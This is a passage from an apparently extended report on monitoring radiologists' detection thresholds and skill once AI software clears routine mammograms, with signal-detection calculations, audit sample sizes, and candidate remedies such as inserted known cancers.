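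Suppose that reading 5,000 routine cases a year would keep the experts' error rate at 2%. The AI's error rate is 1.5%, so having experts read those cases adds 25 errors. After subtracting these, the net gain is 255 errors avoided, or one for every 20 cases read. If disuse raised the experts' error rate only to 3%, the net gain would be 45, or one for every 111 cases. We don't know whether 5,000 cases would be enough to maintain the experts' skill, and the answer affects the result as much as the chance of withdrawal does. But leaving out the calculation treats the experts' routine skill as having no value, which is right only if they will never have to read those cases again.

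## Checking experts after the change

An operator can learn how far experts' thresholds and skills have moved only by measuring them. The measurements have to start before the AI takes over the routine cases, because the operator can't find out later how well an expert used to read those cases.

Before routing begins, the AI version that will do the routing scores the full caseload for several months to provide a baseline. For each case, the operator stores the AI's score, the expert's decision and reading time, and the true answer when it arrives. The experts also take a test on a reference set that contains both routine cases and cases like those they will still read after the change. They should take it twice before launch, because knowing the format may improve their results, and that gain could hide a loss of skill. If possible, a few experts should stay on unrouted work for comparison,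 because new scanners or a change in the patients can alter everyone's results at the same time.

### Separating the causes

After launch, the operator compares each expert's live results with her baseline within bands of AI score. If the AI clears exams with scores of 1 to 5, exams with a score of 8 are still the same kind of exam as before. If an expert's results are unchanged in every band, she has not changed, and any difference in her overall figures is a composition effect. If her results within the bands have moved, the reference set can show whether her threshold or her discriminability is responsible, because its cases stay the same.

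The hit rate is sensitivity and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity, so the earlier formula for d′ becomes z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The same two rates give the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The threshold c is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and a higher c means a stricter reader. If an expert raises no false alarms or finds every positive, z is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a psychology study of mental imagery, handles this by adding half a case to the affected count.

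Suppose three radiologists get identical results on a test of 200 women with cancer and 200 healthy women before the AI is launched, and take the test again a year later.

| | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three before launch | 160 (80%) | 20 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Radiologist A after a year | 174 (87%) | 32 (16%) | 2.12 | −0.07 |
| Radiologist B after a year | 148 (74%) | 28 (14%) | 1.72 | 0.22 |
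| Radiologist C after a year | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Radiologist A's sensitivity has risen and her specificity has fallen from 90% to 84%, but her d′ is the same, so she has lowered her threshold without losing skill. Radiologist B misses more cancers and raises more false alarms, which a threshold shift can't explain. Radiologist C's discriminability has fallen. She found 160 cancers while raising 40 false alarms, and with her old discriminability she would have found 180 with the same number of false alarms. Her decline is the easiest to miss because she finds as many cancers as before, so a manager might conclude that she has only become readier to recall women.

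Chance affects d′ more than c. With 200 cases of each kind, the change in c between two tests has a standard error of about 0.11, and the change in d′ about 0.22. Radiologist A's shift of 0.29 is therefore probably real, while B's fall of 0.40 is less than two standard errors and calls for another test. (This treats the two tests as independent. Using the same cases twice should reduce the error somewhat.)

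The formulas also assume that both bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, the calculated d′ can fall when the threshold is lowered, even with no loss of skill. For example, if the evidence from cancers varied one and a half times as much as the evidence from healthy breasts, lowering the threshold from 1.88 to 1.56 (the ideal shift at the Norwegian cut-off) would reduce the calculated d′ from 2.49 to 2.39. A small fall in d′ alongside a lower threshold is therefore weak evidence of skill loss.

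Live results and test results together narrow down the cause further:

| Live results within score bands | Reference set | Likely cause of any change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Case mix |
| More hits and more false alarms | Lower c, same d′ | Lower threshold |
| Fewer hits and more false alarms | Lower d′ | Lost skill |
| Unchanged | Lower d′ on the routine part only | Lost skill on routine cases |
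| Fewer hits and shorter reading times | Unchanged | Haste, inattention or early stopping |

The last row matters because people usually try harder on a test. A radiologist who stops searching too early at the end of a long list may still do well on the reference set, and retraining her would not help.

### Why the usual measures mislead

Most hospitals already track recall rates and positive predictive values, and will be tempted to compare them with old benchmarks. The table shows what would happen to a hypothetical group of radiologists who start with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It uses the Norwegian prevalences per 100,000 women screened and assumes the AI removes 28% of the false alarms, as in Malmö.

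| | Before routing | After, readers unchanged | After, readers worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams read | 100,000 | 44,567 | 44,567 |
| Cancers found | 553 of 692 | 541 of 676 | 507 of 676 |
| False alarms | 2,979 | 2,145 | 2,574 |
| Recall rate | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 15.7% | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Share of answers correct | 96.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

Readers who have not changed appear to recall too many women and to make more mistakes. The worse readers miss a quarter of the cancers and raise a fifth more false alarms than they should, yet their positive predictive value is higher than the pre-launch benchmark. A hospital that relied on positive predictive value would conclude that routing had improved its radiologists.

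Positive predictive value depends so heavily on prevalence that it means little when the caseload changes. It was 71% in the reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, where half of the women had cancer, but the same sensitivity and specificity would give less than 2% at the original Norwegian prevalence. Raw accuracy is also flawed, because it mostly reflects the negatives. A radiologist who recalled nobody on the routed list would be right 98.5% of the time.

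### How many positives an audit needs

A standard formula gives the number of positives needed in each period to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₁ to p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm about the experts at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 85% to 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 positives before launch and another 900 afterwards. The number of cases needed to find that many positives depends on prevalence, so the table lists it for each band of AI scores, based on the counts from Bergan and colleagues.

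| AI score | Exams | Screen-detected cancers | Prevalence | Exams needed for 900 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,406 | 617 | 5.9% | 15,000 |
| 8–9 | 18,636 | 50 | 0.27% | 335,000 |
| 6–7 | 15,297 | 6 | 0.04% | 2.3 million |
| 6–10 (remaining) | 44,339 | 673 | 1.52% | 59,000 |
| 1–5 (cleared) | 55,150 | 15 | 0.027% | 3.3 million |

A large programme can therefore check the sensitivity of its radiologists as a group on the remaining caseload, at least for exams with a score of 10. It can't check each radiologist separately. If a radiologist reads 4,500 routed exams a year, about 68 will show a cancer, so reaching 900 cancers would take about 13 years.

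Live audit cannot measure sensitivity on routine cases, even for radiologists as a group. A programme would have to screen about six million women to accumulate 3.3 million cleared exams, and radiologists would have to read all of those exams, which is the work that routing was meant to save. Programmes therefore have to use a reference set to measure skill on routine positives.

False alarms are much easier to audit. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3% on routine negatives takes only about 765 exams in each period. An operator who sends experts a small random sample of routine cases can therefore find out fairly quickly whether they have begun to see ordinary variation as abnormal. The sample will contain hardly any cancers, so good results don't show that the experts would find one.

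The routine positives for the reference set are also scarce, though the operator needs to collect them only once. At the Norwegian rate, finding 100 screen-detected cancers with scores of 1 to 5 would take about 370,000 past exams. Interval cancers that were visible on the previous mammogram can be added. According to *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022), about half of interval cancers are, so including them would reduce the number of past exams needed to about 150,000. Most hospitals would still have to pool their records.

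Every expert can then read the same 100 cancers. Testing a single expert on these would reliably detect only a large fall in sensitivity, from 85% to about 69%. Averaging across many experts can detect smaller falls that they share, but the result strictly applies only to those 100 cancers and may differ for other cancers.

### How well test sets predict clinical work

Breast screening has used reference sets for decades. In Britain, radiologists and other readers take a test called PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, compared its results with everyday work in England. For each of 536 readers, they counted the cancers missed in the test over three years and the cancers missed in ordinary screening but caught by a second reader. The correlation between the two counts was 0.23. They conclude that the test "accurately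 reflects" real performance, but at this correlation one measure accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The true relationship is probably stronger, because both counts are small and noisy, but a poor test result alone is weak evidence of how well a reader does in clinical work.

In a conference abstract, *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) grouped 447 readers by how many women they recalled and how many cancers they found in real-life screening. Readers who found many cancers, whether they recalled many women or few, separated cancers from normal exams better in the PERFORMS test than readers who recalled many women and found few cancers. So the test picks up some of the differences in discriminability that matter in the clinic.

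*Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) is the closest comparison of test and clinical readings. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 exams that they had reported in the clinic. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between their test and clinical answers was 0.72 to 0.73 when they had the woman's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they did not. Agreement was only 0.77 between the two sets of answers from five other readers who took the same test twice, so the change of setting added little to ordinary inconsistency. Because agreement was higher with earlier mammograms, a reference set should include them wherever experts have them in practice. Agreement was also lower for some readers than for others, which is another reason to trust group results more than individual ones.

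Sensitivity tended to be higher in these tests than in the clinic, while specificity was nearly the same. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and the selection of cases may explain part of it. In five of the ten sets, half of the cancers were ones the reader had missed in the clinic, a much larger share than in ordinary work. Since readers are inconsistent, they would find some of those on a second look and miss fewer of the ones they had found before.

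Test sets are worse at predicting absolute levels of performance. According to Sechopoulos and colleagues, the Dutch programme relied on a laboratory study that predicted radiologists would find 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women at a recall rate of 2%. In 2011, radiologists found 6.3 per 1,000 at a recall rate of 2.1%, though the programme's switch to digital mammography in the meantime may account for some of the difference. Tests can also exaggerate how much readers differ. Gur and colleagues found that nine radiologists' results varied more in the laboratory than in the clinic.

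An operator should therefore use a reference set to compare experts with their earlier results, and should not treat a sensitivity of 85% on the set as a forecast of sensitivity in the clinic. None of these studies followed readers whose easy cases had gone to AI, so it is unknown whether a drop in scores on the set predicts an equal drop in performance during an AI outage.

### Artificial prevalence, known tests and memorised cases

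Reference sets contain far more positives than experts normally see, which shifts an expert's threshold towards a level she would not use at work. Two tests can still be compared fairly if this effect is equally strong in both, but a long test could erase a real change in threshold by giving every expert time to adapt. Short tests, or test cases hidden in routine work as in the study by Evans and colleagues, reduce this problem. Hidden cases also keep experts from knowing that they are being tested, but hospitals need a way to intercept the false reports, and experts should agree to the practice in advance.

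Readers' thresholds on a test seem to be somewhat related to their later clinical work. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers for two years before and two years after the year of their first test. The 28 whose cancer detection rate rose had a median test sensitivity of 92.5% and specificity of 66.5%. The other 13 had medians of 85% and 83%. Those medians give a d′ of about 1.9 for the first group and 2.0 for the second, so the groups differed mainly in threshold. However, the readers who improved had started with lower detection rates, so some of their gain may be regression to the mean.

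Taking a test can also change how readers judge cases. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases meant to teach readers which harmless features need no recall. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 317 readers' results in the ordinary tests before and after this set, and found a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. The two ordinary tests may have differed in difficulty. Even so, an operator who wants to measure thresholds should avoid giving experts feedback on the reference set. Qenam and colleagues describe modern tests that show participants the answer to each case as soon as they finish. This feedback makes the tests useful for teaching, but it also helps people memorise the cases.

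Experts may recognise repeated cases even without feedback. *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of lighting and brain scans, left more than six months between two readings because earlier research had found that readers clearly recognised images repeated after a short interval. An operator can also alternate between two sets of cases of similar difficulty. To check whether memory is still a problem, the operator could use the method from *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, which mixed repeated chest X-rays with others in random order and asked radiologists which patients they remembered.

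Operators can also record how suspicious the expert is of each case during live work. Sechopoulos and colleagues had 21 Dutch radiologists swipe across a tablet after each exam, from "normal" at one end to "malignant" at the other, while a webcam photographed the case number. In a pilot session, this slowed reading by an estimated 8%. The ratings let an operator calculate sensitivity and false alarms at every threshold, without assuming equally wide bell curves. But at the programme's 2018 detection rate, the 42,215 ratings would include only about 280 screen-detected cancers.

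### Auditing the cases the AI has cleared

Operators also need to know how often the AI is wrong, which they can check by having people read a sample of the cases it has cleared. Cancer is even rarer in these cases than it was in the exams radiologists screened before routing. In the Norwegian data, auditors would see one screen-detected cancer in about 3,700 exams. An audit of 2,000 cleared exams would have a 58% chance of containing none, so finding no errors would be little reassurance.

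When a cancer does appear, the auditor is prone to miss it. In the studies of professionals, thresholds shifted by 0.05 to 0.24 standard deviations per unit of log odds. If the same rates applied as prevalence fell from 0.69% in ordinary screening to 0.027% in the audit, a radiologist who finds 73% of cancers in ordinary screening would find only 43% to 67% of equally visible cancers in the audit. These prevalences go well beyond the range that anyone has tested, but a drop in sensitivity is plausible. Feedback may not help, because nearly all of it would confirm that the auditor was right to clear the exam. Caruso and colleagues describe such a run of confirmed negatives as the reason feedback makes people more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare.

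If auditors know that the AI has cleared an exam, they may expect to find nothing and search less. Mixing cleared exams into the ordinary list without a label avoids this and places them among exams where cancer is more common. The operator can also add known cancers of the kind the AI misses and count how many the auditors find. If they find 60% of the added cancers and 8 others that the AI had cleared, the best estimate is that the sample contained about 13 AI errors (8 / 0.6). Counting only the 8 would make the AI seem safer than it is, because the auditors probably missed some of its errors too.

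### Late and missing outcomes

Misses are discovered much later than false alarms, so sensitivity looks too high at first. Sechopoulos and colleagues had to wait two years for the cancer registry to identify cancers among women whom radiologists had not recalled. The Norwegian programme found 78% of cancers when interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) were counted, but its sensitivity would have appeared to be 100% before any interval cancers were diagnosed.

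Double reading reveals misses earlier, because a cancer that only the second reader flags is one the first reader missed. A hospital that drops the second reader as it introduces routing loses this information when it needs it. Even with two readers, cancers that both miss and cancers in exams that the software clears and nobody reads stay hidden until later. By then the hospital may have replaced the software.

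The operator must therefore compare periods with equally complete follow-up. If results from three years ago include interval cancers and last year's do not, sensitivity will seem to have risen. It also helps to report early signs separately, such as reading times and false alarms within score bands, and to label sensitivity as provisional until the two years of follow-up are complete.

### Triggers for action

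Before they start sending easy cases to AI, hospitals should decide which performance results will lead to an investigation. Yee (2010), in *Low-performing mammographers need additional training*, reports that a panel of 10 radiologists used performance data from hundreds of American colleagues to set criteria for identifying those who might need more training. Criteria set for a full caseload have to be recalculated once AI takes the easy cases, or hospitals will flag radiologists who read as well as before.

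The following triggers are examples for a programme with the 400-case reference set described above:

- The false-alarm rate within a score band differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain in two consecutive quarters. The expert then takes the reference test early.
- c moves by more than 0.2 while d′ stays about the same. The operator compares the shift with the one predicted for the new case mix before deciding whether it is unwelcome.
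- d′ falls by more than 0.4, and a second test with different cases confirms it.
- Average sensitivity on the routine part falls by more than 10 percentage points across the group. The operator stops counting on the experts as a fallback until they have regained the skill.
- Reading time within a score band falls by more than 15%, which may be an early sign of hurried searches.

Confirmation matters because a programme that tests many people will get some bad results by chance. If 20 experts take the test twice a year and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about two experts a year will appear to have changed when they have not. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the result reduces that to about one every ten years. Waiting for the second result also delays action on a real loss of skill, so an operator may reasonably act on one result if the expert is about to take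 over routine cases.

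## Keeping thresholds and skills in order

A shifted threshold doesn't always need correcting, since a lower one may be right for a list with more cancers. If it does, the operator has to know whether to raise or lower it. Psychologists have mostly looked for ways to stop people missing rare targets, so most of the remedies they have tested make people readier to call a case positive. These remedies suit a radiologist who has become too reluctant to recall women, a moderator left with few violations, or an auditor reading exams that the AI has cleared. They would do harm if a radiologist already recalls too many women. Remedies for lost skill have much less evidence behind them.

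### Telling experts how common positives are

The simplest remedy is to tell experts how common positive cases are on their list, so that they don't have to guess from the cases they see. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) told people before each simulated baggage image how likely it was to contain a target. The information was always correct, but it had only a modest effect on how long people searched before answering "no".

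Ishibashi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lau and Huang, in which the background colour showed whether the chance of a target was 50% or 10%. People adjusted their search times to the colour, but how often they missed targets depended on how common targets were across the whole session, even when the colour was always right. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that people form their estimate of how common targets are over many cases, and that instructions can modify but not override it.

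Instructions may have more influence when people never learn whether they were right. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) gave two groups of students the same search task without feedback. Every display contained one or two targets. They told one group this but told the other to expect "up to two", which implied that some displays had none. The second group found fewer targets, raised fewer false alarms and gave up sooner, and the difference lasted throughout the experiment. Cox and colleagues suggest that people who expect few targets search less, find fewer and take this as confirmation that there are few. They tested one group after the other instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

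Radiologists learn about most of their misses late or never, so what a hospital tells them on the first day of routing could have a lasting effect. The hospital should explain which exams the AI has removed as well as giving the new cancer prevalence, because the prevalence alone could push thresholds too low. Sending this information costs almost nothing, but radiologists may read more slowly if they expect more cancers. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of giving radiologists this information when they read a routed list.

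A related remedy for experts who read both routed and unrouted lists is to label which list each case comes from. Lau and Huang's coloured backgrounds served as labels but did not change the miss rate when the two kinds of trial were mixed. Reading each list in a separate session should work better, because people seem to estimate prevalence over about four dozen cases. But cancers are so rare on both lists that radiologists might need much longer to adjust. American airport screeners have a similar problem because, as Cox and colleagues note, they move between standard and PreCheck lanes, where the right expectation may differ.

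### Feedback on both kinds of error

Prompt feedback tends to make people stricter when positives are rare, which limits its use as a remedy. Its effect also depends on what it emphasises. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which people who received exaggerated reports of their misses after each block of images became too lenient, the reverse of the usual effect at low prevalence.

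A hospital can show radiologists the cancers they missed, with the original mammogram beside the later diagnosis. It should report false alarms for the same group of women at the same time. Otherwise, radiologists would hear about false alarms first, which could gradually make them less willing to recall women for more tests.

Caruso and colleagues also cite research in which delayed feedback disrupted the learning that people do without noticing but left deliberate learning intact. A late report may therefore help a radiologist who studies it and decides to change, but it probably won't shift her threshold by itself. This remedy mainly requires linking hospital records to the cancer registry and giving radiologists time to review their cases. No trial has tested it under routing either.

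### Short bursts of practice

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common, a design described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). People searched 1,000 simulated baggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The ten bursts had 40 images each. Half of these images contained a target, and people received feedback on every answer. The bursts kept people's thresholds low, so they missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. People also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same.

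The bursts worked only when people got feedback during them and none between them. Cox and colleagues report that in a version with feedback throughout, the bursts had a negligible effect on the searches that followed, presumably because the feedback showed people that targets had become rare again. Radiologists get little prompt feedback in ordinary work, which should help the effect of a burst last into that work.

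Professionals also respond to bursts. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had screeners search five sets of bags, with banned objects rare in all but the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners found more of the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. According to Chen and Howe, bursts both improved d′ and lowered the threshold in this study and in a study of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

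The drawback is the extra work, because the effect wears off after a few dozen cases and the bursts have to be repeated. The 2007 experiment used one burst per hundred images, adding 40% to the workload. At the 67 seconds that German radiologists spent on each exam not tagged as normal, a burst of 40 mammograms would take about 45 minutes. That is too long for everyday reading, but it may be worthwhile before a session in which positives are exceptionally rare, such as an audit of cleared exams.

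### Inserting known positives

Known positives can also be scattered one at a time through ordinary work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 displays, and the students got no feedback on these. Some students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the others, all containing a T and followed by feedback. They found more of the rare Ts than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. For the other students, a single burst of 50 displays, half with a T, worked about as well.

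The inserted targets have to resemble the ones that people miss. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, adding known positives raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they didn't inspect more items before giving up. A hospital that inserted only obvious lumps might therefore do little to improve detection of faint calcifications.

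Becker and colleagues found that inserting known positives helped even without feedback, apparently by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people who miss an inserted target would otherwise not know it was there.

An L is hard to mistake for a T, so we can learn little from these experiments about false alarms in mammography. Chen and Howe used more ambiguous images in one of their two experiments. They wanted to know whether inserted positives, which they call catch trials, could replace the second reader in breast screening at no extra cost. In the double-screening condition, two students searched each image, and a third person settled disagreements. Targets appeared in 4% of the images.

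In the catch-trial condition, only one student searched each image, and students used the time saved to search extra images containing targets, which raised target prevalence to 44%. The students knew why the extra images were there and received feedback on them. Two other people checked the ordinary images that the student had flagged, and a target counted as found if either of them agreed.

The first experiment used letters and gave weak evidence that d′ was higher with catch trials. In the second, students looked for discs with fuzzy edges, representing cancers, and had to ignore sharp-edged ones, representing harmless lumps. Catch trials probably increased the share of targets found, with odds of about 9 to 1 when the data were resampled. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and the odds that d′ had improved were slightly worse than even. Chen and Howe concluded that they could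 not recommend a clinical trial.

In each experiment, only 13 or 14 students per condition did the initial search, and none were radiologists. The catch-trial condition also removed the second reader, so the comparison can't show how known positives would affect a radiologist whose work otherwise stayed the same. The benefit of a second reader, which serves as the benchmark, is also uncertain. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed fewer targets than single readers, but Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which the second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first.

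The 44% prevalence was also far higher than a hospital would use. To reach it on the Norwegian routed list, a hospital would have to add about 760 known cancers for every 1,000 exams. Adding only 10 per 1,000 would raise prevalence from 1.52% to 2.5%. If radiologists responded to inserted cancers as they would to real ones, at the rate estimated from the baggage experiment, their thresholds would fall by about 0.1 standard deviations. With a d′ of 2.5 and a starting sensitivity of 73%, they would find about 0.5 more cancers and raise about 8 more false alarms per 1,000 real exams. They would read only 1% more exams, though the hospital would also have to collect suitable cases and intercept the reports on them.

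Airports already use inserted positives routinely. Becker and colleagues say many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a fictional gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. American screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made their work more engaging.

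This is encouraging evidence from professionals at work, but the system combines fictional threats with monitoring and training, so we can't tell which of them helped. Performance data are also classified, so outsiders can't easily learn how many fictional threats work best. The airport results don't contradict Chen and Howe's, because airports added the threats to existing work instead of using them to replace a second screener. False alarms are also easier to resolve at an airport, where staff can open a suspicious bag within minutes, than in mammography, where a woman who is recalled has to come back for tests.

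### Returning a share of routine cases

Experts could read a random share of the cases the AI would otherwise settle, to keep up their skill on routine ones. Suppose ten radiologists split the Norwegian exams over one year, with one radiologist reading each exam. Returning 5% of the 55,150 cleared exams would give them about 2,760 more to read, or 276 each.

At 39 seconds an exam, as for the German exams tagged as normal, this reading would take about 30 hours. If the radiologists wrongly recalled 1% of the women, as in Malmö, about 28 healthy women would need further tests. At about an hour of a radiologist's time for each, the recalls would take almost as long as the reading.

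The returned exams would contain an average of 0.75 screen-detected cancers a year, and none in nearly half of all years. Each radiologist would see such a cancer among them about once every 13 years. The returned exams would therefore give radiologists practice in recognizing normal breasts but almost none in detecting cancer.

They also make cancer rarer on the radiologists' list. The table shows how far thresholds might move back towards being strict if radiologists responded at the rate estimated from the baggage experiment.

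| Share of cleared exams returned | Exams returned | Screen-detected cancers among them | Hours of reading | Prevalence of the whole list | Shift towards strictness (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.52% | 0 |
| 5% | 2,760 | 0.75 | 30 | 1.43% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 11,030 | 3 | 120 | 1.22% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 27,575 | 7.5 | 300 | 0.95% | 0.10 |
| All | 55,150 | 15 | 600 | 0.69% | 0.17 |

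Returning 5% of the exams to radiologists to maintain their skills would shift their threshold too little to matter. Returning half would undo more than half of the predicted change in threshold. That might be welcome if radiologists had become too lenient, but it would be a mistake if their threshold was already right, because adding plainly normal exams does not make a doubtful exam less likely to show cancer.

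Adding known positives to the returned exams addresses both problems. About 42 cancers of the kind that the AI scores low would bring the prevalence of the whole list back to 1.52%, but each radiologist would see only about four of them a year, which is very little practice. If every radiologist read all 42, cancers would make up 2.3% of each list, which could lower their thresholds. An operator who wants to give radiologists more practice should do it in separate sessions.

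The returned exams should arrive unlabelled in the ordinary list, so that radiologists don't treat them as a formality. Besides giving radiologists practice, these exams provide the false-alarm figures on routine cases that an audit needs. Archived exams with known outcomes could be used instead. They give immediate feedback and cause no needless recalls, but they may come from older scanners. Nobody has tested whether returned cases preserve skill, or whether 5% would be enough.

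### Periods without AI, simulation and minimum volumes

A hospital could instead switch the AI off for 5% of the year, or about two and a half weeks. Each radiologist would read as many routine exams as with a 5% random share, but all together and in their natural mix. Radiologists would also practice for an outage, including the return to a prevalence of 0.69%. Staffing would be difficult because more than twice as many exams would reach the radiologists during those weeks.

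The colonoscopy studies give mixed, indirect evidence on whether days without AI protect skill. Detection on those days fell in Poland but not in Japan, and neither study tested them as a remedy. We also don't know whether one long period without AI protects skill better than several short ones. One reason to prefer several is that recent practice predicted pilots' precision better than total experience did.

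Simulation avoids the staffing problem. Radiologists could read archived exams at the speed and prevalence of a real outage, or read a set rich in the cancers that the AI normally handles. The optional PERFORMS set on harmless features is a related example, though the study of its effect on recall had no control group. Operators must keep practice cases separate from the reference set. A session in which half the exams show cancer is also a burst of positive cases, so it may lower radiologists' thresholds for a while afterwards.

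Minimum reading volumes, like England's, are already in use, but the evidence for them comes only from comparisons of different radiologists. After routing, an operator can meet them by sharing the remaining exams among fewer radiologists, but this leaves fewer people to take over if the AI fails. If a group of ten that used to read 100,000 exams a year were cut to five, each would have to read at a rate of 20,000 a year during a full outage, instead of 10,000. Radiologists can also meet a minimum that counts only total exams without reading any routine ones. Operators could set a separate minimum for routine cases, but there is no evidence on what it should be.

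### Easy cases for trainees

Trainees could read some of the exams the AI has cleared, and the AI's decision would stand unless they flagged the exam. Suppose a trainee reads 2,000 of these exams a year and flags 5%. A senior radiologist would have 100 exams to check, which at 67 seconds each would take less than two hours a year. The trainee would learn the range of normal appearances at little risk to patients.

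But those 2,000 exams would contain only about one screen-detected cancer every two years. Clear examples of cancer are mostly among the exams with the highest AI scores. If the AI clears only low-scoring exams, the high-scoring ones still reach the radiologists, who can share them with trainees. If it also decides the most suspicious exams, the hospital has to reserve some low-scoring and some high-scoring exams.

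The best evidence for reserving easy cases for trainees is Hornsby and Love's experiment with beginners. No study has compared trainees with and without reserved cases in a hospital that routes exams to AI.

### Which remedy to try first

The table below gives the remedy that seems most sensible to try first for each problem. No trial has tested any of these remedies with experts whose easy cases go to AI, so the last column describes evidence from other settings.

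| Diagnosed problem | First remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Figures changed only because the case mix did | Correct the comparison and leave the expert alone | Strong, since it follows from arithmetic |
| Threshold too strict | Insert a few known positives like those being missed, with feedback | Moderate: several laboratory experiments and airport use, but false alarms may rise |
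| Threshold too lenient | Explain the prevalence and what the AI removed, and review false alarms | Weak: information had small or inconsistent effects, and one training set had no control group |
| Threshold carried over between lists | Read each list in a separate, labelled session | Weak: labels alone did not change misses |
| Searches end too soon | Insert known positives and check reading times | Weak to moderate: people searched longer in most experiments, but not all |
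| More false alarms on routine negatives through lost skill | Return a random share of routine cases | Untested |
| More misses on routine positives through lost skill | Practise on known routine positives in separate sessions | Untested for this purpose |
| Experts unprepared for an outage | Schedule short periods without AI, or simulate them | Untested as a remedy, with mixed indirect evidence from colonoscopy |
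| Too few cases for each expert | Share the work among fewer experts, if the fallback allows it | Weak: comparisons of different radiologists |
| Trainees never see easy cases | Reserve clear negatives and clear positives for them | Weak: one short experiment with beginners |
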